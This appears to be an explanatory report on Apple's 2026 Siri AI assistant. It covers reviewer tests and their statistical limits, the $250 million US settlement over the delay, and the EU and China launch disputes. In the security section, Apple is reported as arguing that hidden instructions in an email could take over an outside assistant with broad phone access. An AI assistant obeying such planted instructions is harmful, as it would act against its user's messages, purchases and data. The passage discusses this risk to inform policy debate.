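The two comparisons in the magazine Stuff covered different abilities. *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini* (Grabham, 2026) compared the two assistants on ten questions in June. *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026) compared Siri with ChatGPT on those questions in July. ChatGPT had drafted the questions and Grabham had adjusted them. They included a riddle about 17 sheep, a four-line poem about Wi-Fi, and a trick question about the winner of the 2034 World Cup.

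None of the ten questions required the user's own data or an action in an app, which are the main things Siri AI adds to an ordinary chatbot. Several were well-known puzzles that a language model may have seen many times in training. Others, such as whether it is ever acceptable to lie, have no single right answer. The question labelled "multi-step reasoning" was about when two trains would meet, so it tested arithmetic rather than the ability to handle a request with several parts. The factual question about the New York subway was also hard to mark, because Gemini gave the fare as $3.00 and ChatGPT, a month later, gave it as $2.90. Grabham called Siri AI "a very positive step" in June and still a work in progress in July.

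Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026) used questions from a 2010 demonstration of Siri, given before Apple bought the company that made it. Pixel Envy's writer, Nick Heer, had already tried them on Apple's Siri in 2018. The old Siri had always had trouble with a request for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office". Siri AI handled it easily, but could not book a table or sell cinema tickets. Heer judged it better than any previous Siri that Apple had released, and "almost as good" as the 2010 demonstration.

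Other users had more trouble with the test versions. In *Siri AI broken*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one tester reported repeatedly getting an error message after asking Siri for the date of the next Friday the 13th. RedShark News mentioned complaints about slow results, misunderstood requests and lost conversations. It also cited a reviewer who thought Siri AI was roughly six months behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

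Reviewers disagreed about whether it could replace those chatbots. *The New Siri AI* describes it as already good enough to do so in everyday use. Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, agreed with the journalist Joanna Stern, who had spent a week with the new Siri, that it was very good, but found Claude far more powerful when connected to other software. The reviewers may use chatbots for different jobs, as *The New Siri AI* mentions trivia questions, while Sparks uses Claude with a whole set of tools.

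### After the release

David Pogue, a technology writer, ran the largest hands-on test in the week of the release. He had used the test version all summer, and now made 125 requests to see how often the released version got things right. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "a life changer". Jason Snell, who runs Six Colors, agreed that it worked well but noted "a few failures" among the 125 requests. Snell thought the failures showed that Apple needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Health. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recommended Pogue's list as a source of ideas for people who had learned to use Siri only for tasks such as timers and reminders.

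Pogue (2026), in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, followed up with a 24-hour log that included a trip to Texas. While packing, he asked his watch when his flight left, and Siri AI gave the flight number and departure time. This was easier than the question about a mother's flight that Apple had demonstrated in 2024, because the flight was his own and the answer didn't depend on delays. Siri AI also found his hotel membership number and used his photos to work out where he had eaten barbecue on an earlier visit.

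Siri failed to find a photo of Pogue with Apple's Tim Cook, whom he had not named in his photo library. When he was hungry and asked for the closest food of any kind, it gave the technically accurate but useless answer of a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

At dinner, Pogue looked at a new photo and told Siri, "Send this to Nicki" (his wife). "And off it goes," he wrote, without mentioning whether Siri had asked him to confirm. The photo was already on the screen, so Siri only had to send it. A request like the one about Ana's photo also requires Siri to find and crop the photo.

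Testers often complained that Siri was slow. Heer (2026), who had also tested the first version, now called Siri "really capable" in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, but it took several seconds to pause audio. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, a log from late October, podfeet (2026) reported that Siri AI took 5 to 10 seconds to pass on the command to open a garage door, which the old Siri had done faster.

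The same log describes requests that worked on most days and failed on others. Podfeet often asks Siri to set a reminder triggered by arriving home. Siri AI usually creates it, but sometimes requires podfeet to unlock the iPhone first, with no pattern that podfeet could find. It also usually sends messages through the Telegram app, but recently it has sometimes replied that it couldn't "send a Telegram". One explanation is that the model does not always respond to the same words with the same action, which would have been much less likely with the old Siri's fixed list of commands.

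Siri AI searched podfeet's personal data well, finding a donation from July 2025 within seconds and giving the pickup time for an order. Persaud (2026) also praised this ability in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, published by BGR on November 8, after Siri AI found the dates of a vacation in her email. Her complaints were about more basic problems. Siri AI sometimes showed its bubble and took her question but then stayed silent. It often answered on the iPhone when she was speaking to her Apple Watch, a problem she had also had with the old Siri.

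Persaud considered Siri AI still not as good as Gemini, whereas Bhutani had found it clearly better at the restaurant task in June. They were mostly judging different abilities: Persaud found Gemini better at detecting which device she was addressing, while Bhutani found Siri AI better at retrieving a message. An assistant needs both abilities, because good message search doesn't help a user whose watch doesn't respond.

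### Follow-up questions and requests in several parts

Testers have much better evidence for the continuing conversation than for the other ability in Gurman's reports. Techlicious asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri listed two, and turned on both when the tester said to turn "those" on as well. Later the tester asked for the latest transaction in Messages and got an older payment. When told it wasn't the most recent, Siri looked again and found the right one.

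Heer asked what was happening at the weekend, then "how about San Francisco?", and Siri AI listed events there. With a booking email on screen, Persaud asked about the transfer to the airport. Siri AI found a friend's message about the transfer in a group chat, and Persaud then asked Siri AI to open a message window so she could check with the friend. The Cult of Mac writer asked about the Phoebe Bridgers concert, and the exchange led to a reminder and a song.

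These conversations were short, with about two to four follow-ups, most of which added a new request or a small correction. They were much easier than the experiments by Laban and colleagues, which revealed the details of a single task bit by bit. The complaints about lost conversations suggest that Siri AI sometimes lost track of even ordinary exchanges, at least before the release.

There is less evidence on how Siri AI handles several requests in one prompt. Android Authority's article highlights the line that Siri AI needed "one request" for the restaurant task, but Bhutani describes at least two. The first apparently covered finding the restaurant and checking its hours, and a separate prompt asked for the email and the lunch appointment. The first prompt is still useful evidence, because Siri AI had to get the restaurant's name from a message and then use it to look up the opening hours.

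It does not settle Gurman's claim about a weather check, an appointment and a message in one sentence. In the keynote tests, too, the user gave the instructions one after the other. People who can hold a conversation with an assistant have less need to make three requests in one sentence, which may be why reviewers rarely tried it.

### How little ten right answers prove

Even if Siri AI answers all ten questions in a test correctly, it might still fail on more than a quarter of such questions. An assistant with a true success rate of 72% would get all ten right about 4% of the time (0.72¹⁰ ≈ 0.04).

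The 72% comes from the Wilson interval, a standard method for finding the range of true rates that fit a test result. When every answer is right, the lower end of the range is n ÷ (n + 3.84), where n is the number of questions and 3.84 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Lowest true success rate in the range |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 30 | 89% |
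| 58 | 94% |
| 125 | 97% |

Comparisons between two assistants are even less reliable. If both get 90% of questions right and fail independently, their scores on a ten-question test will differ about 69% of the time, and by two points or more about 24% of the time. A reviewer could therefore declare a winner when the two are equally accurate.

But small tests can reveal large improvements. If Siri AI were no better than the old Siri at naming Super Bowl winners, it would get all ten of ten randomly chosen games right only about once in 40,000 tries. Ten right answers would show that it had improved, but not whether it now succeeded 80% or 99% of the time.

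Pogue's test was large enough to give a more precise estimate. If "a few failures" meant five out of 125, the success rate would be 96%, with a plausible range of about 91% to 98%. But this calculation assumes the 125 requests are a random sample of what people ask, and Pogue wrote them himself.

### Chosen questions, single attempts and changing software

Pogue openly chose a hectic day for his log so that readers could "see the potential". Podfeet collects the occasions when Siri AI delights or fails, so its log leaves out the many unremarkable ones. Both choices are reasonable in an article meant to show what the software can do, but nobody can calculate a success rate from either log. A fairer sample would include every request a group of users made in a week.

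Most testers also report a single attempt at each task, which hides inconsistency. Heer tried the restaurant booking several times. Sometimes Siri AI said it couldn't book and suggested adding the dinner to the calendar. Other times it added the dinner without waiting for an answer and offered to call the restaurant. Podfeet noticed the trouble with reminders and Telegram only by making the same requests on walk after walk.

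Mistakes about personal data are also hard to notice, because people often ask when they have forgotten the answer. The Cult of Mac writer noticed that the party had not been six years ago, but might have missed an error about an older party. Siri AI cites its sources, so a user can open the email and check. In everyday use many people won't, and they may count a wrong answer as a success.

Test results also depend on the device. Velasco (2026), in *I spent a week with Siri AI*, used an iPhone 17 Pro, one of the phones with the better voices and dictation. Siri AI can find only what the phone has already indexed, so tests in the first days after installation may show worse search results than later tests would.

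Finally, test results go out of date as the software changes. Podfeet found that opening an old Siri conversation on the Mac sometimes made the windows of unrelated apps appear, and a friend reproduced the fault. Podfeet reported it to Apple, and it was gone in macOS 27.2. By then, most of the detailed comparisons with Gemini and ChatGPT were at least three months old, and Apple's competitors had also had time to improve.

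### Usage figures and a reader poll

Apple has said how much people use Siri, but not how satisfied they are with it. At the iPhone event on September 9, Rincon said users make more than 2.5 billion requests a day, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple* (2026) reported. Siri AI was not yet available to the public, so the figure is for the old Siri. It shows that people found some use for Siri despite its reputation, but it also counts repeated attempts, so a person who repeats a failed command three times adds three requests.

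In a reader poll that appeared with Bhutani's Android Authority article, 36% of the 72 people who had voted would consider switching between iPhone and Android for better AI features. About half of those would do so only if the features protected their privacy and handled data locally. Readers of an Android site who choose to vote are not typical phone owners, and the question was about AI in general rather than Siri AI.

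At Apple's scale, differences in failure rate that no reviewer could detect would affect many people. If Siri AI handled all 2.5 billion daily requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 25 million failures a day, and a 5% rate would mean 125 million.

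## The settlement over the delay and the limits in the EU and China

In the United States, some iPhone owners who had paid for a better Siri long before anyone could test it sued Apple over the delay. Owners in the European Union still can't use it on their phones, and Apple and the regulators blame each other for that. Apple hasn't released it in China either.

### The class action

On March 19, 2025, twelve days after Apple confirmed that the personal Siri was late, Peter Landsheft sued the company in a federal court in northern California. The suit was a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group with the same complaint. Seven similar cases later joined it, according to the parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026).

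The buyers argued that Apple had advertised Siri features that did not yet exist. According to Quartz (2026), they claimed they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known. By July 2025, their complaint included claims under the consumer-protection laws of California and 37 other states, as well as claims of fraud, breach of warranty and unjust enrichment.

Apple denied all the allegations and in September 2025 asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the buyers had not properly alleged that they relied on any false statement. Reliance matters because someone who bought an iPhone 16 for its camera lost little when Siri was late.

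The two sides met a mediator three times between October 2025 and March 2026. On May 5, five weeks before Apple presented Siri AI, they agreed that Apple would pay $250 million. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* quotes the buyers' lawyers, who said a trial carried risks, including "the timing of the features' ultimate deployment". Their caution makes sense, since the phones might well have had the missing features by the time of a trial.

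### Who can claim, and how much

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States, other than for resale. They must have bought it between June 10, 2024, the day Apple demonstrated the personal Siri, and March 29, 2025. About 37 million devices qualify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

iClarified (2026) reported that claimants must certify that they expected certain Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive them. Apple's lawyers proposed to open claims on September 21, a week after Apple released Siri AI for the same phones, so by then the complaint was mainly about the delay. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) had called the lawsuit "a case about timing" in May.

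The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 if few people claim or fall if many do. The lawyers' fees, estimated at $70 million in Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026), come out of the same $250 million fund. The table divides the remaining $180 million and ignores administrative and other smaller costs.

| Payment per iPhone | iPhones with a valid claim | Share of the 37 million |
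|---|---|---|
| $25 | 7.2 million | 19% |
| $61 | 3.0 million | 8% |
| $95 | 1.9 million | 5% |

In November the lawyers told the court that, based on early claims, claimants would probably get at least $61 per iPhone, according to a news item on the page of MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). If every owner claimed, the payment would be about $5 per phone, so the lawyers seem to expect claims for no more than about one eligible phone in twelve.

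The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on July 17 and overruled objectors who wanted more money for some buyers. Fortune (2026) had reported that approval ten weeks before the judge gave it. As of December 5, 2026, people have until December 21 to file claims. MacRumors (2026) reported that the judge will hold the final approval hearing on February 24, 2027, and that payments will not start until several months later. An appeal could delay them further.

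The settlement does not end a separate suit by investors, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, who say they lost billions in the stock market because of the delays.

### What a settlement can prove

The agreement is good evidence of what the buyers alleged and what Apple will pay, but it does not establish that Apple deceived anyone. Apple "continues to deny any and all alleged wrongdoing", and the court had not certified a class for trial. The terms forbid both sides from suggesting that the payment is an admission. A company may settle a case it expects to win because a trial is expensive and it could still lose. The buyers' lawyers still believed their claims had merit. The payment comes to less than $7 for each phone covered, which could reflect weak claims, small losses or a compromise, so it doesn't measure the harm.

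In the settlement, both sides accepted that the evidence they had exchanged confirmed "the existence, development, and marketing" of the disputed features. This gives Federighi some support in his earlier argument with Gruber about whether the Siri of 2024 was real. However, lawyers for both sides negotiated the wording, and it doesn't indicate when the software ran or how often it failed.

Apple also said in the agreement that it had delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features and expected to add the missing Siri features at no extra cost. It did so for American buyers in September.

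### Why Siri AI is on European Macs but not iPhones

Apple announced on the day of the WWDC keynote that it would leave Siri AI out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 throughout the EU. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), users there would also go without the Siri app, the new writing tools and the Camera app's Siri mode. Siri AI would be unavailable on the Apple Watch too, because it depends on the iPhone, and developers in the EU could not test their iPhone apps with it. EU users would still get Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro.

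The difference comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors. Its strictest duties apply only to "gatekeepers", and only for products designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Those products include iOS and iPadOS but not macOS or visionOS (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). Apple can therefore give Siri AI special access to a Mac without having to offer competitors the same.

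Article 6(7) of the law requires interoperability on the iPhone. Other companies' services must be able to use any iOS feature that Apple's own services use, free of charge and equally well. Apple may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but the dispute is partly about how far those measures may go.

The economic think tank Bruegel listed what an assistant needs from a phone: the gesture that opens it, the content of the screen, the actions it can take in apps, and the models on the device. With equal access, a user could let ChatGPT search the phone's messages and send a reply, much as Siri AI does. Extensions, which Bloomberg reported in March, would do much less, because Siri would still control the interaction and pass questions to the chatbot.

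### Apple's security argument

Apple argued that the Commission's interpretation would force it to give any assistant "nearly unlimited access" to a phone from the day Siri AI launched. An outside assistant could then read messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user watching. Hidden instructions in an email might take over that assistant, and its developer might not have Apple's safeguards.

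Apple had made the case at greater length on May 13, when the Commission asked for comments on similar rules for Google's Android. In its response, Apple (2026) wrote that consent screens aren't enough because people can't judge how the permissions they give to several apps will interact. It added that encryption doesn't help once an app has permission to read the decrypted data. Apple concluded that only the operating system can enforce limits across all apps.

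Apple proposed a Trusted System Agent, a layer of its own software between outside assistants and the phone. If someone asked ChatGPT to send Ana a photo, ChatGPT would presumably pass the request to Apple's agent. The agent would check that the user had asked for this, then find and send the photo without giving ChatGPT access to the whole library. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the agent over 18 months.

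The risk of prompt injection is real, but Apple also has commercial reasons to resist. In the same response, Apple complains that competitors would get a free ride on technology it had spent years developing. Eight months earlier, in a submission on the DMA's first review, Apple (2025) had asked the EU to repeal the law.

### The replies from the Commission and Apple's critics

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the law prevents a company from releasing new features. In the full statement, which Gruber (2026) reproduced, Regnier said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of offering a compliant solution. During that time, Europeans could not have chosen any other AI agent on the iPhone.

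The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The gradual introduction over 18 months that Apple describes is very likely the same proposal as the 18-month exemption the Commission describes. The law does stop Apple from launching Siri AI on the terms it wants, as Apple says, but the Commission is right that Apple could launch it by opening the iPhone to competitors at once.

Apple and the Commission differ more on what equal access would involve. Regnier told reporters that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. So the Commission expects some protection for users' data, which does not sound like the nearly unlimited access Apple described.

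A Commission official also cited competition as a reason for refusing the delay. The official told the Financial Times that Siri AI could have become entrenched during "at least two years if not more" without competitors, according to MacRumors. Bruegel made a similar argument about Google's Gemini on Android, saying that AI services improve with use, so an early lead can be hard to reverse.

Apple's critics doubted its motives as well as its timetable. One of them, Cardoso, compared Apple's privacy and security model to "a Jenga tower" that depends on extreme control and might collapse once Apple has to open it (The Verge Today, 2026).

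The Trusted System Agent also existed only as a proposal. Apple first suggested it in November 2025 but wanted assurances from the Commission before building it, according to the Financial Times report quoted by Gruber (2026). Gruber sided with Apple because, without them, the company might spend up to two years on software for the EU that turned out not to comply. Michael Tsai's blog (2026) called the agent "vaporware" and noted that Apple's App Store does not approve apps that break the rules, even if their developers promise to comply later.

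Both objections are reasonable, and an outsider can't settle the dispute without seeing the proposal. Apple told journalists the proposal was quite detailed, while the Commission official described it as little more than a general concept.

Pixel Envy argued that the launch on the Mac weakens Apple's security case. A Mac often holds the same messages and photos as an iPhone, and outside agents can already control the Mac with the user's permission. Still, Apple is free to make that permission harder to give on the Mac, as it did in the test version of macOS 27.3, while the DMA limits its freedom to do so on the iPhone.

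### The example of Google

Google took the opposite approach and built Gemini into Android in the EU before the Commission had decided what access competitors should get. In mid-July, the Commission ordered Google to give other AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google must carry out the 32-page decision by 2027. European Android users can use Gemini in the meantime.

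The order does not bind Apple, which stressed in May that the draft rules applied only to Android. But it shows roughly what the Commission is likely to ask for. Gruber could not imagine Apple accepting such a system on iOS, particularly if outside assistants could run in the background without restriction.

### The position in December 2026

Apple CEO Tim Cook spoke with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, on June 30. The Commission called the exchange "constructive" and said work was continuing, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. A search in December 2026 found no later agreement and no date for a launch on the iPhone or iPad.

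Apple also held back its first Apple Intelligence features in the EU, then released them in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. This time Apple and the EU disagree about what Apple must offer its competitors, so more time alone may not be enough to allow a release.

### China

Apple mentioned China only in a one-sentence footnote to its June announcement, The Verge Today reported. Regulation is also the obstacle in China, where 2023 rules on generative AI require many services to undergo a security assessment and register before they are released to the public. A foreign company can meet these requirements more easily by using a Chinese company's approved models. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. He said this before Apple presented Siri AI, so his statement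 doesn't establish whose models a Chinese version would use or when one might be released.

### How many people the redesign reaches

Neither the number of iPhones in use nor the 2.5 billion daily requests, which went to the old Siri, shows how many people use Siri AI. Even a newer total could combine requests to both assistants, because the old Siri still works in the EU and China.

Apple wrote in May of its "hundreds of millions of European users", which gives a rough idea of how many people the EU dispute could affect. The dispute keeps Siri AI from fewer people than that, because some of these users live outside the EU and many have phones that are too old to run it. Language is a further limit, since someone in Berlin can't speak German to Siri AI on a new Mac, though someone in Paris can speak French to it.
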